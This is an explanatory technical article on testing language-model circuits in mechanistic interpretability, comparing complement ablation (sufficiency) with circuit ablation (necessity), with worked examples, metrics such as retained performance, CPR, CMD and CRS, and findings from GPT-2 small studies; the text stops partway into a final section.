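# Testing a Circuit by Ablating Its Complement, and by Ablating the Circuit Itself

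## What are a circuit, its complement and an ablation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers break a network into components and try to work out what each one contributes. Much of their work on language models concerns circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think carries out one particular task, such as making a verb agree with its subject or picking the right name to finish a sentence. Two experiments are standard for testing this hypothesis. In one, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit alone can still do the task. In the other, they disable the circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task.

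### The model as a graph

The language models in this report are transformers, which split input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small network that processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

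*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that every head and every MLP block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, without overwriting earlier outputs. Every later component takes its input from that total. A head in the tenth layer therefore receives the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks in the nine layers below. Since the input is a sum, researchers can split it back into its terms and treat each term as a separate connection. The code does not compute these connections separately, but describing the model this way does not change its output.

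The result is a computational graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, plus an input node for the tokens and an output node for the logits. An edge runs from each node to every later node, carrying the earlier node's output to the later node's input.

Most work on circuits has used GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP block. These 144 heads and twelve MLP blocks, plus the input and output, make 158 nodes, the count given in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026). There are many more edges than nodes, partly because each head has three separate inputs. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. The permitted connections include 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491, which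 papers usually round to 32,000.

The researcher decides how finely to divide the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the options: whole heads and MLP blocks, individual neurons, or a separate node for each component at each token position. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) divides the model more finely, using features as nodes. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that a second network has learned to pick out and that people can often name.

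### Circuit and complement

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph that contains the input node, the output node and a chosen set of edges connecting them. The complement is all the edges that are not in the circuit, along with the nodes they touch.

Under this definition, a node can belong to both the circuit and its complement. Take a model with only two heads, A and B, where B is in a later layer than A. It has six edges: input to A, input to B, input to output, A to B, A to output and B to output. Suppose the claimed circuit consists of two parallel paths, one from the input through A to the output and one from the input through B to the output. The complement then has the remaining two edges, A to B and input to output. Both heads are in the circuit, and they are also in the complement because it contains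 the edge from A to B.

Some researchers choose nodes rather than edges, so the circuit in this example is the pair A and B. That makes the claim looser, because A's output now also reaches B through a connection that the original claim left out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the two ways of testing a circuit and calls testing by nodes more permissive for this reason. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend testing a circuit edge by edge if it is stated as a set of edges.

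### A task and a score

A circuit is always defined for a particular task. The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

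Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the sentence. A difference of d means that the model gives the correct name e^d times the probability of the other name, so a positive difference means that the correct name is more probable. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, a factor of about 35, and it gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

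The subtraction cancels anything in the model that raises both names' logits equally, such as whatever makes a name likely after "gave a drink to", so the score measures only the choice between Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend logit difference over raw probability partly because it detects components that push towards the wrong answer, which probability can miss.

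### Why a circuit cannot run by itself

A circuit cannot be run alone without substitutes for the inputs it normally receives from the rest of the model. A head in the circuit computes its output from a sum with a term for every earlier node, and the circuit may include only four or five of those terms. Leaving the others out of the sum is the same as setting them to zero, and the model never trained with those terms at zero.

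So every cut edge needs a replacement value. Ablation here means replacing an internal value during a run so that it no longer carries the information under study. Three kinds of ablation are common.

*Zero ablation* replaces the value with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They point out that later components may rely on the value's average as a constant offset, which zeroing removes.

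*Mean ablation* replaces the value with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and loses what differs between them.

*Counterfactual ablation* replaces the value with the one that the same component produces on a matched corrupted prompt, a copy of the original with the task-relevant words changed. For the sentence above, a pair might look like this:

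- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to"

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits, corrupts its prompts in this way. With Bob as the giver, neither Mary nor John occurs twice, so the sentence no longer has a right answer, but its length, grammar and setting are unchanged. A value from the corrupted run therefore still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which one. Wang and colleagues wanted the same effect from mean ablation, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary sentences from the task would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, because that is true of every one of them.

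Counterfactual ablation has many other names, including activation patching, interchange intervention, resample ablation and symmetric token replacement. Rarer kinds of ablation, listed in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), include optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions, and Gaussian noising, which adds random noise to the token vectors. The same circuit can score quite differently under different kinds of ablation, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit only together with a stated replacement rule.

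Counterfactual ablation takes two passes through the model. Researchers first run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node. They then run the clean prompt, replacing some of the values that each node adds up as its input. In complement ablation, an edge in the circuit carries its source node's output from the current run, and an edge in the complement carries the stored output from the corrupted run. Circuit ablation, or knocking the circuit out, swaps the two sets, so that the circuit's edges carry stored outputs and all other edges carry current ones. In both cases, researchers measure the logit difference at the end of the second pass.

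A live edge carries whatever its source node computes during the altered run. This can differ from what the node computes in the untouched model, because the node may have received replacement values. In the example with heads A and B, knocking out the circuit leaves the edge from A to B live, but A's only input now comes from the corrupted prompt, so A sends B exactly what it would have sent on that prompt.

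### Retained performance and importance

F(S) is the model's average task score when everything outside the set S is ablated. Wang and colleagues introduced this definition, with logit difference as the score. Four values of F describe both experiments. The scores in this table are invented.

| Quantity | Live | Ablated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(M) | the whole model | nothing | 4 |
| F(C) | the circuit | the complement | 3 |
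| F(M without C) | the complement | the circuit | 1 |
| F(∅) | nothing | everything | 0 |

Retained performance, P, is the share of the model's performance that survives complement ablation:

P = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75

Importance, I, is the share that circuit ablation destroys:

I = (F(M) − F(M without C)) / (F(M) − F(∅)) = (4 − 1) / (4 − 0) = 0.75

A circuit is sufficient for the task if P is near 1, and necessary for it if I is near 1. Necessity here applies to the circuit as a whole, so the model may not need every part of a necessary circuit.

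Both formulas subtract F(∅), the score with everything ablated, because that score need not be zero. When every value comes from the corrupted prompt, the result is the same as running the model on that prompt. With Bob as the giver, the prompt gives little basis for favouring Mary over John, so F(∅) should be close to 0. Zhang and Nanda instead put the indirect object in the giver's place ("Mary gave a drink to"), which makes John the right answer. The fully ablated model will then favour John about as strongly as the intact model favours Mary, so F(∅) would be around −4 in the invented example. A circuit that favoured neither name, with F(C) = 0, would have a P of 0.5 under Zhang and Nanda's corruption and 0 with Bob as the giver.

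P can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lower the correct name's score. A circuit that leaves out such heads can score higher than the full model. If F(C) were 5, for example, P would be 1.25. Whether this is desirable depends on what the circuit is for, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures. One rewards high performance, and the other counts any departure from the full model's behaviour, in either direction, as an error.

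The literature's terminology is inconsistent. Many papers follow Marks and colleagues in calling P "faithfulness", but Wang and colleagues used that word for the plain gap between F(M) and F(C), where lower is better. Conmy and colleagues compare the full probability distributions of the model and circuit instead of a task score, and lower is again better. Khadka rescales that comparison so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the result with every edge cut.

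Papers usually report importance in reverse, so a low score means that the circuit mattered. Marks and colleagues compute the faithfulness of the complement and call it completeness. In the notation above, completeness is 1 − I, which is 0.25 for the invented circuit and 0 for a perfect one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use these terms in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, aiming for a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has a similar reversed score called necessity, which is the accuracy that remains after the circuit is removed. Wang and colleagues used "completeness" for a stricter requirement, that the circuit and the model still behave alike when you remove any part of the circuit from both. "Subset completeness" is a safer name for that requirement.

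The invented numbers happen to make P and I both 0.75. F(C) appears only in the formula for P, and F(M without C) only in the formula for I, and researchers have to measure the two in separate experiments. If F(M without C) had been 4 instead of 1, P would still be 0.75 and I would be 0.

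## Why does ablating everything outside a circuit test sufficiency?

Complement ablation keeps the components outside the circuit in place but removes their contribution to the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines a circuit as sufficient for a behaviour if the model still shows the behaviour under this ablation, with every edge outside the circuit carrying values from a corrupted run.

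### One run, step by step

In the earlier model with two heads, the circuit consists of the two parallel paths through A and B, and the complement consists of the edge from A to B and the direct edge from the input to the output. Complement ablation works as follows.

1. Researchers run the corrupted prompt, in which Bob gives the drink, and store what each node puts out.
2. They start a second run on the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink. Head A receives the clean tokens along a circuit edge, so it computes exactly what it computes in the intact model.
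3. Head B also receives the clean tokens. But A's contribution to B's input arrives along an outside edge, so researchers replace it with A's stored output from the Bob prompt. B computes its own output from this mixture.
4. The output node adds up what A and B have just computed. In place of the clean token vectors, it receives the stored ones from the Bob prompt.
5. Researchers subtract John's logit from Mary's. The average over many pairs of prompts is F(C), from which they calculate retained performance, P.

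Every edge outside the circuit carries the value it would have on the Bob prompt, which gives the model little basis for favouring Mary over John. If the altered run still favours Mary strongly, the preference must come from values that depend on the clean prompt, and only circuit edges carry those values. This argument doesn't require knowing what A and B compute.

The formula for P follows the same reasoning. Write f(x, y) for the average score when the circuit processes prompt x and the outside edges carry stored values from prompt y. The intact model is f(clean, clean), the fully ablated model is f(corrupted, corrupted), and complement ablation is f(clean, corrupted). So

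P = [f(clean, corrupted) − f(corrupted, corrupted)] / [f(clean, clean) − f(corrupted, corrupted)]

The numerator measures how much the score rises when only the circuit's prompt changes, so that the circuit alone gets the clean information. The denominator measures how much the score rises when the whole model gets it.

### What a pass and a failure show

The outside edges still carry everything the two prompts have in common, including that Mary and John are the people in the story. A high P therefore shows only that the circuit can do the task given this background, not that it could produce "Mary" without it. For this reason, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats the score as an upper bound on what a circuit could do by itself.

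The choice of corrupted prompt determines what counts as background. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping values between these prompts tests the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. Any component that establishes that the answer is a country does the same thing on both prompts, so a circuit can leave it out and still pass. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. In the indirect object task, that means changing all the names. If the stored values come from a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, the edges outside the circuit no longer carry "Mary" and "John" as candidates, so the circuit has to supply the names as well as choose between them.

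Showing that a circuit can perform a task also doesn't show that the model relies on it. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), the test establishes how much performance the circuit can support, but other components may be able to do the same work. Complement ablation cannot detect those components because it switches them off before measuring anything.

A low P is harder to interpret, because it has two possible causes. The circuit may lack something it needs. If B depends on a signal from A that John occurs twice, cutting the edge from A to B will ruin B's output. Alternatively, the circuit may be complete, but the replacement values may have distorted the result. In step 3, B receives tokens from a sentence in which John occurs twice, together with a signal from A computed on a sentence in which no name is repeated. That combination may never have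 occurred in training, so the model's response to it is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Replacement values can also favor a wrong answer. If the corrupted prompt has Mary as the giver, the outside edges carry evidence for John, which can outweigh the output of a circuit that is working properly.

Trying a different replacement value can distinguish between these explanations. If performance recovers when the edge carries a different value that is equally uninformative about the task, the circuit did not need the edge. Putting the missing edge back does not distinguish between them, because it returns the missing information and removes the harmful value at the same time.

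### The indirect object circuit

In the best-known result of this kind, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They assigned each head to particular positions in the sentence, so the circuit included only 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They then mean-ablated every other head.

The model's average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original performance. A logit difference of 3.10 makes the correct name about 22 times as likely as the other name, compared with about 35 times for the intact model. The 87% is F(C)/F(M), which doesn't subtract F(∅) as the formula for P does. This should make little difference, because averages over sentences with three unrelated names contain nothing that favours either name.

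Wang and colleagues did not ablate any MLP blocks in this experiment, so all twelve could still process the output of the 26 heads. In early tests, knocking out any single MLP block other than the first did little harm, but knocking out all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. The result therefore shows that the 26 heads are sufficient when combined with all the MLP blocks. Later work also found that the 87% figure changes considerably with the ablation method.

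A good score under complement ablation does not settle which circuit is better. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out eight backup heads and the two heads that lower the correct name's score. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1. The naive circuit was therefore closer to the model in performance than the circuit they proposed, and it was also smaller. They preferred the larger circuit because it did better on other tests, in which they removed groups of heads from both the circuit and the model.

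### Ablating the complement or restoring the circuit

Complement ablation is one of four related experiments. Researchers can start from a clean prompt and ablate, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore, which means inserting values stored from a clean run. In either case they can change the circuit or its complement. Miller and colleagues list the result that each combination should give if the circuit is right:

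| Prompt | Intervention | Part changed | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate | Complement | Performance survives |
| Clean | Ablate | Circuit | Performance disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore clean values | Circuit | Performance returns |
| Corrupted | Restore clean values | Complement | Performance stays absent |

Researchers test sufficiency both by ablating the complement and by restoring the circuit. Of seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed, four ablated the complement and three restored the circuit. In both experiments, the circuit has clean information and everything else starts with corrupted information, but different parts of the model are held fixed. Complement ablation fixes the values outside the circuit and lets the circuit compute, while restoring fixes the circuit's values and lets everything outside it compute, including components that read from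 the circuit.

This makes restoring the more permissive test, as an invented circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda helps to show. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else matters. Let the corrupted prompt be "World Peace", and consider three claims about which components make up the circuit:

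| Claimed circuit | Restoring the circuit on "World Peace" | Ablating the complement on "Nobel Peace" |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | Passes: the neuron is live and reads the restored output of the head | Fails: the neuron's output is fixed at its "World Peace" value |
| Neuron only | Passes: the stored value already reflects what the head did on the clean prompt | Fails: the neuron receives the head's "World Peace" output |
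| Head and neuron | Passes | Passes |

The head passes alone because its restored signal leaves through a connection outside the claimed circuit. The neuron passes alone because its stored value comes from an untouched clean run, in which every earlier component ran normally. In general, restoring needs only a cross-section of the true circuit, meaning a set of values that together carry all the relevant information at one stage, while complement ablation needs the whole chain from input to output because a clean signal can travel only along edges in the circuit.

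*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 forum post, compares all four experiments on the possible subcircuits of a toy network. Several subcircuits got a perfect score when restored in a corrupted run. On complement ablation, which the post calls "independence", a single subcircuit scored highest, although versions of it with the same nodes but different edges all scored the same. The network is tiny and the post tested only four inputs, but the result fits the reasoning above.

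The permissive test is sometimes the more useful one. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They used Pythia models, which suit this because copies saved at many stages of training are available. Their prompts came in pairs such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". The score, G, was the log probability of "is" minus the log probability of "are".

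To measure the sufficiency of a component, they ran the singular sentence and inserted the component's values from the plural one. They then calculated how far the score had moved towards the plural score:

sufficiency = (G on the singular − G after the swap) / (G on the singular − G on the plural)

Suppose G is 3 for the singular sentence and −3 for the plural. If swapping one attention head lowers G from 3 to −2.4, the head's sufficiency is 5.4/6, or 0.9, which means the swap has 90% of the effect of changing the noun.

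Yao and colleagues decided against the usual test because a circuit's complement is hard to define, "especially when evaluating single components". The complement of one head is nearly the entire model, including the neurons that register whether the subject is plural and whatever turns the head's output into a verb. Without these, the head would have no information to move and nothing to receive it, so even the most important head in the model would probably score near zero. Swapping can show that a head controls the verb, but not that it does the task without the components around it.

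The method let them follow the circuit through training. Their larger model, with about a billion parameters, got 99.0% of sentence pairs right by step 2,000 of 143,000. Its accuracy changed little after that, but the components behind it kept changing. Two attention heads carried the information about grammatical number early on, and a different head carried it later. The number of neurons involved also tended to fall, and by the end 18 neurons and a single head were enough to capture the main channel for agreement. To compare stages of training, they counted the neurons in the smallest top-ranked group that was at least 50% sufficient and at least 50% necessary. That is a low bar, because such a group can leave half of the effect unexplained.

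### Why size matters

The whole model always passes the test, because when the circuit contains every edge, there is nothing to ablate, so F(C) equals F(M) and P is 1. A circuit with 95% of the edges may do nearly as well but would explain almost nothing. P is therefore informative only alongside the circuit's size.

One simple check is to compare a circuit with random sets of the same number of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 such sets, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This rules out the possibility that any set of that size would do. But the test is easy to pass, because a small random set of edges is unlikely to form a working path from input to output.

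Another approach is to fix the circuit's size and report its performance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories, for which the model gave the expected next word a probability of at least 80%. With circuits limited to 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 kept at least 95% of the model's performance, and the average was 1.01 times the full model's performance. Each circuit had to account for only one prompt, which is much easier than accounting for a whole family of sentences.

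Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of error when they mean-ablated everything else. At the same level of error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models.

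One of their tasks was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine edges and 12 nodes, each as small as a single neuron or attention head channel. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

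Gao and colleagues replaced ablated activations with their averages over the general training data. Averages over the task's own prompts would have kept the information that a string is open, but these mostly remove even that, so the circuits had to compute more of what the task requires.

### Averaging over circuit sizes

Most methods for finding circuits produce a ranking of edges or components by importance. Researchers turn the ranking into a circuit by choosing a cutoff, and the choice can decide which method looks best. The MIB benchmark avoids the choice by testing each method at many sizes. If C_k is the method's circuit when it may include a proportion k of the model's edges, and P(C_k) is that circuit's retained performance, then Mueller and colleagues define two scores:

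circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ P(C_k) dk

circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − P(C_k)| dk

CPR is the area under the curve of performance against size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and the horizontal line at 1, and the ideal is 0. The benchmark measures P at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model) and joins the points with straight lines. A circuit specified by nodes counts as containing all the edges that leave those nodes. If it includes only some of a node's neurons, each outgoing edge counts as that fraction of an edge.

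If a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50%, and only the complete model works, the straight-line approximation gives a CMD of about 0.75. Random rankings score close to this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, lists values from 0.68 to 0.75 for random rankings on language models. The best methods reached 0.02 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

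Since P can exceed 1, so can CPR. One entry in the competition combined the edge scores of four methods and achieved a CPR of 2.43 on the same task. Averaged over all sizes, its circuits had more than twice the model's preference for the correct name. The same entry had a CMD of 0.03. A single set of circuits cannot achieve both scores, because CMD is always at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, so the entry must have selected different edges to maximise performance than to match the model.

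Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise CPR for rewarding this overshoot. They also object that both scores weight sizes evenly. The range from 20% to 100% of the model makes up four fifths of either score, although a circuit of that size is no use as an explanation. Circuits below 1% of the model, which are the ones people might hope to understand, make up less than a hundredth. Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, averages performance over the logarithm of size and counts anything above 1 as 1:

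CRS = Σ w_j · min(1, P(C_j)) / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on the logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. The change can reverse the ranking of two methods. On a verb agreement task, one method recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while another recovered nothing below about 1% of the model and then overshot. The second method had the higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a marginally better CMD, but the first had the higher CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

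All three scores grade methods for finding circuits. A good score means a method tends to rank the right components near the top, but anyone who wants to rely on one particular circuit still has to check that circuit's own performance and size.

### What counts as a minimal circuit

Researchers often say that they want the minimal sufficient circuit, and the phrase has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

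- v₁ computes x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six components by XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is sufficient if the XOR of its components is x₂ for every input.

| Notion | Requirement for a sufficient circuit | Example |
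|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It contains at least one part whose removal breaks it | v₁ and v₆, although v₆ does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃, although v₁ would work without the other two |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit in the network has fewer parts | v₁ |

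Quasi-minimality is a very weak requirement, since a circuit with one indispensable component meets it no matter how many unnecessary components it also has. More than one circuit can still satisfy the stronger notions. The circuit made of v₁ and the circuit made of v₂ and v₄ are both subset-minimal, yet they share no components. Both would pass a sufficiency test perfectly, so passing doesn't show that a circuit is the only one in the network able to do the task.

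Many published circuits make no claim to be minimal in any of these senses. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically test only whether a set of components is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest. Wang and colleagues did check their 26 heads for unnecessary members, but they used a looser criterion, counting a head as useful if removing some set of other heads made its contribution visible. They needed to remove other heads because several heads do similar jobs, so removing just one may change little. Every head passed, some by as little as 1% of the model's original score.

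Finding minimal circuits also takes a lot of computation. A common method starts with the whole model and tests each component in turn, deleting it if the rest is still sufficient. For a model with n components, one pass takes n tests. Repeating the passes until no more components can be deleted takes up to about n² tests and guarantees only local minimality. A single pass would guarantee subset-minimality if sufficiency were monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. Sufficiency is not monotonic in the toy network, where v₁ is sufficient but adding v₂ changes the output to x₂ XOR x₁. Language models can behave in the same way, because adding a head that lowers the correct name's score can make a sufficient circuit insufficient.

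Hadad and colleagues prove that sufficiency becomes monotonic under a stricter definition, which requires the circuit to match the model over continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values. The replacement values must cover everything the model could produce on those inputs, in any combination. They tested this approach on small image classifiers, using software that can prove such properties. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of circuits found the ordinary way, by checking a sample of inputs, matched the model throughout the surrounding range of inputs. The proof-based method achieved 100% with slightly larger circuits. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the average circuit grew from about 13 neurons to 16, and the time to find it rose from a third of a second to ten minutes. Verification software cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so sufficiency claims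 about language models still depend on samples of prompts.

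## Why is ablating the circuit itself a coarser test?

Ablating the circuit tests whether the rest of the model can do the task without it. If the rest cannot, the circuit counts as necessary. But ablating one indispensable connection can reduce performance as much as ablating the whole mechanism, so a mostly wrong set of edges that includes this connection can get the same result as the correct set.

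### A sufficiency test of everything else

In the model with heads A and B, circuit ablation leaves two edges live, one from A to B and one from input to output. The A-to-B edge carries nothing from the clean prompt, so the only clean information that reaches the output is the token vectors on the input-to-output edge. The experiment therefore measures whether that edge can favour Mary, and nothing A and B would compute from the clean prompt affects the result.

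The formulas for P and I lead to the same conclusion. The complement of C is a set of edges like any other, so it has a retained performance of its own:

P(complement of C) = (F(M without C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Subtracting this from 1 gives:

1 − P(complement of C) = [F(M) − F(∅) − F(M without C) + F(∅)] / (F(M) − F(∅))

= (F(M) − F(M without C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

= I(C)

A circuit's importance is therefore 1 minus the retained performance of its complement. Marks et al. and Arora et al. report the complement's retained performance as completeness.

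In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They scored the circuits' complements on the same scale, and the complements did about as badly as randomly chosen circuits.

The identity holds only if both experiments use the same prompts, score and replacement values. It fails, for example, if P comes from mean ablation and I from zero ablation. Each part that researchers may ablate must also belong to exactly one of the two sets, the circuit or the complement. Testing the example circuit by whole heads would violate this condition, because A and B have edges in both sets. The identity still holds if some components are left live, provided that they are live in all four measurements. If researchers never ablate the MLP blocks, for instance, F(∅) is the score with every attention head ablated.

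An I near 1 thus shows that the complement cannot do the task. A set of edges fails at a task if it lacks any one thing the task requires, so the result shows only that the circuit contains at least one of those things. A P near 1 shows that the circuit contains all of them, apart from the background that the replacement values supply.

Some definitions of necessity are even weaker. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) is a study of how models complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Kim and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating its heads decreases performance, without saying by how much. By that standard, a circuit with an I of 0.1 is necessary.

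### One essential edge is enough

Suppose a model has an essential edge e, so that ablating e alone brings the score down to F(∅), and ablating more edges never raises it again. If a set C contains e, its complement lacks e and scores F(∅), so I(C) is 1. This holds whether C is the complete mechanism, e by itself, or e plus a thousand edges unrelated to the task.

Many sets meet this condition. Any given edge e lies in exactly half of a graph's edge sets, because each set without e has exactly one partner that differs only by including e. If GPT-2 small had a single essential edge for some task, half of all possible circuits in the model would have an importance of 1.

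The proportion rises with the number of essential edges. For example, a model might pass information from its input through nine nodes in a row to its output, along ten edges, with each node receiving only what the previous one sends. If researchers ablate any of these edges, every later node computes from a corrupted value, and the model gives the same output as it would on the corrupted prompt. F(S) therefore equals F(M) if S contains all ten edges, and F(∅) otherwise.

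| Claimed circuit | P (complement ablation) | I (circuit ablation) |
|---|---|---|
| No edges | 0 | 0 |
| Edge 4 only | 0 | 1 |
| Every edge except edge 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten edges | 1 | 1 |

Ten edges have 2^10 = 1,024 possible subsets. All 1,023 nonempty subsets pass circuit ablation, but only the full chain passes complement ablation.

When every score is either F(M) or F(∅), a set passes circuit ablation exactly when its complement fails complement ablation. Each set is the complement of exactly one other set, so the number that pass circuit ablation equals the number that fail complement ablation. This is why these two numbers add up to 1,024. It also means that the fewer sets can do the task alone, the more sets look necessary. In a model with a lot of redundancy, many sets can do the task alone, so circuit ablation can be the harder test to pass.

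The chain contains no useless edges, so it only shows that circuit ablation can pass a circuit with missing edges. Adding ten edges that carry nothing relevant shows that it can also pass a circuit with wrong ones. Of the 1,048,576 subsets of these twenty edges, circuit ablation passes the 1,047,552 (99.9%) that contain at least one chain edge. One of these consists of edge 4 and all ten useless edges. Its importance is still 1, even though it omits nine tenths of the mechanism and ten of its eleven edges are wrong.

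Only the 1,024 subsets that contain the whole chain pass complement ablation. All but one of these also include useless edges, so passing the test rules out missing edges but not unnecessary ones.

### Random controls and subset tests

Researchers often compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of the same size. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, removes exactly as many random edges as the circuit contains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes such a control in its definition of necessity:

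necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The random set comes from outside the circuit and contains the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit does. This control rules out the possibility that removing any set of that size would have done the same damage.

Ablating the circuit itself does not detect a circuit that is mostly wrong. Suppose that the ten-edge chain sits inside a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 32,491 edges, and that the other edges do not matter. About 90% of random sets of 325 edges, 1% of the total, would contain no chain edge and do no damage, so a circuit of that size that destroyed performance would stand out. But a set of one chain edge and 324 arbitrary ones would also destroy performance.

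The source of the random sets also matters. Shi and colleagues tried drawing them from the complement and from the whole model. A set from the complement contains none of the circuit's edges, so if any of those edges is essential, knocking out the circuit can easily do more damage than knocking out the random set. A set from the whole model may share edges with the circuit. Shi and colleagues suggest that all the edges in a circuit may be essential, in which case knocking out a random set that includes some of them will do similar damage. They conclude that the effect of knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

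They also propose a stricter version of circuit ablation, called the independence test, which checks whether the complement's score on each prompt is statistically related to the intact model's score on the same prompt. This can detect a complement that does slightly better on prompts where the intact model scores well, even if the complement's average score is near zero. The test is stricter about the complement but not about the circuit. In the ten-edge chain, cutting edge 4 alone blocks everything that distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, just as cutting all ten edges does.

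Subset completeness, the older requirement from Wang and colleagues, is much more demanding. As a formula, it requires that for every set K of parts in the circuit:

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

If K is empty, this compares F(C) with F(M), as complement ablation does. If K is the whole circuit, it compares F(∅) with F(M without C), as circuit ablation does. The two standard experiments are therefore the two extreme cases of subset completeness. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample of the cases in between. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) cites concerns that small samples give unreliable results and instead adopts circuit ablation, which gives a clear result but is a less demanding test.

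### When the argument fails

Either of the argument's two premises can be false. A model may have no essential edge, because other parts compensate when researchers cut one. In the ordinary circuits that Senthil Kumar tested edge by edge, the median share of edges whose removal lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points was zero.

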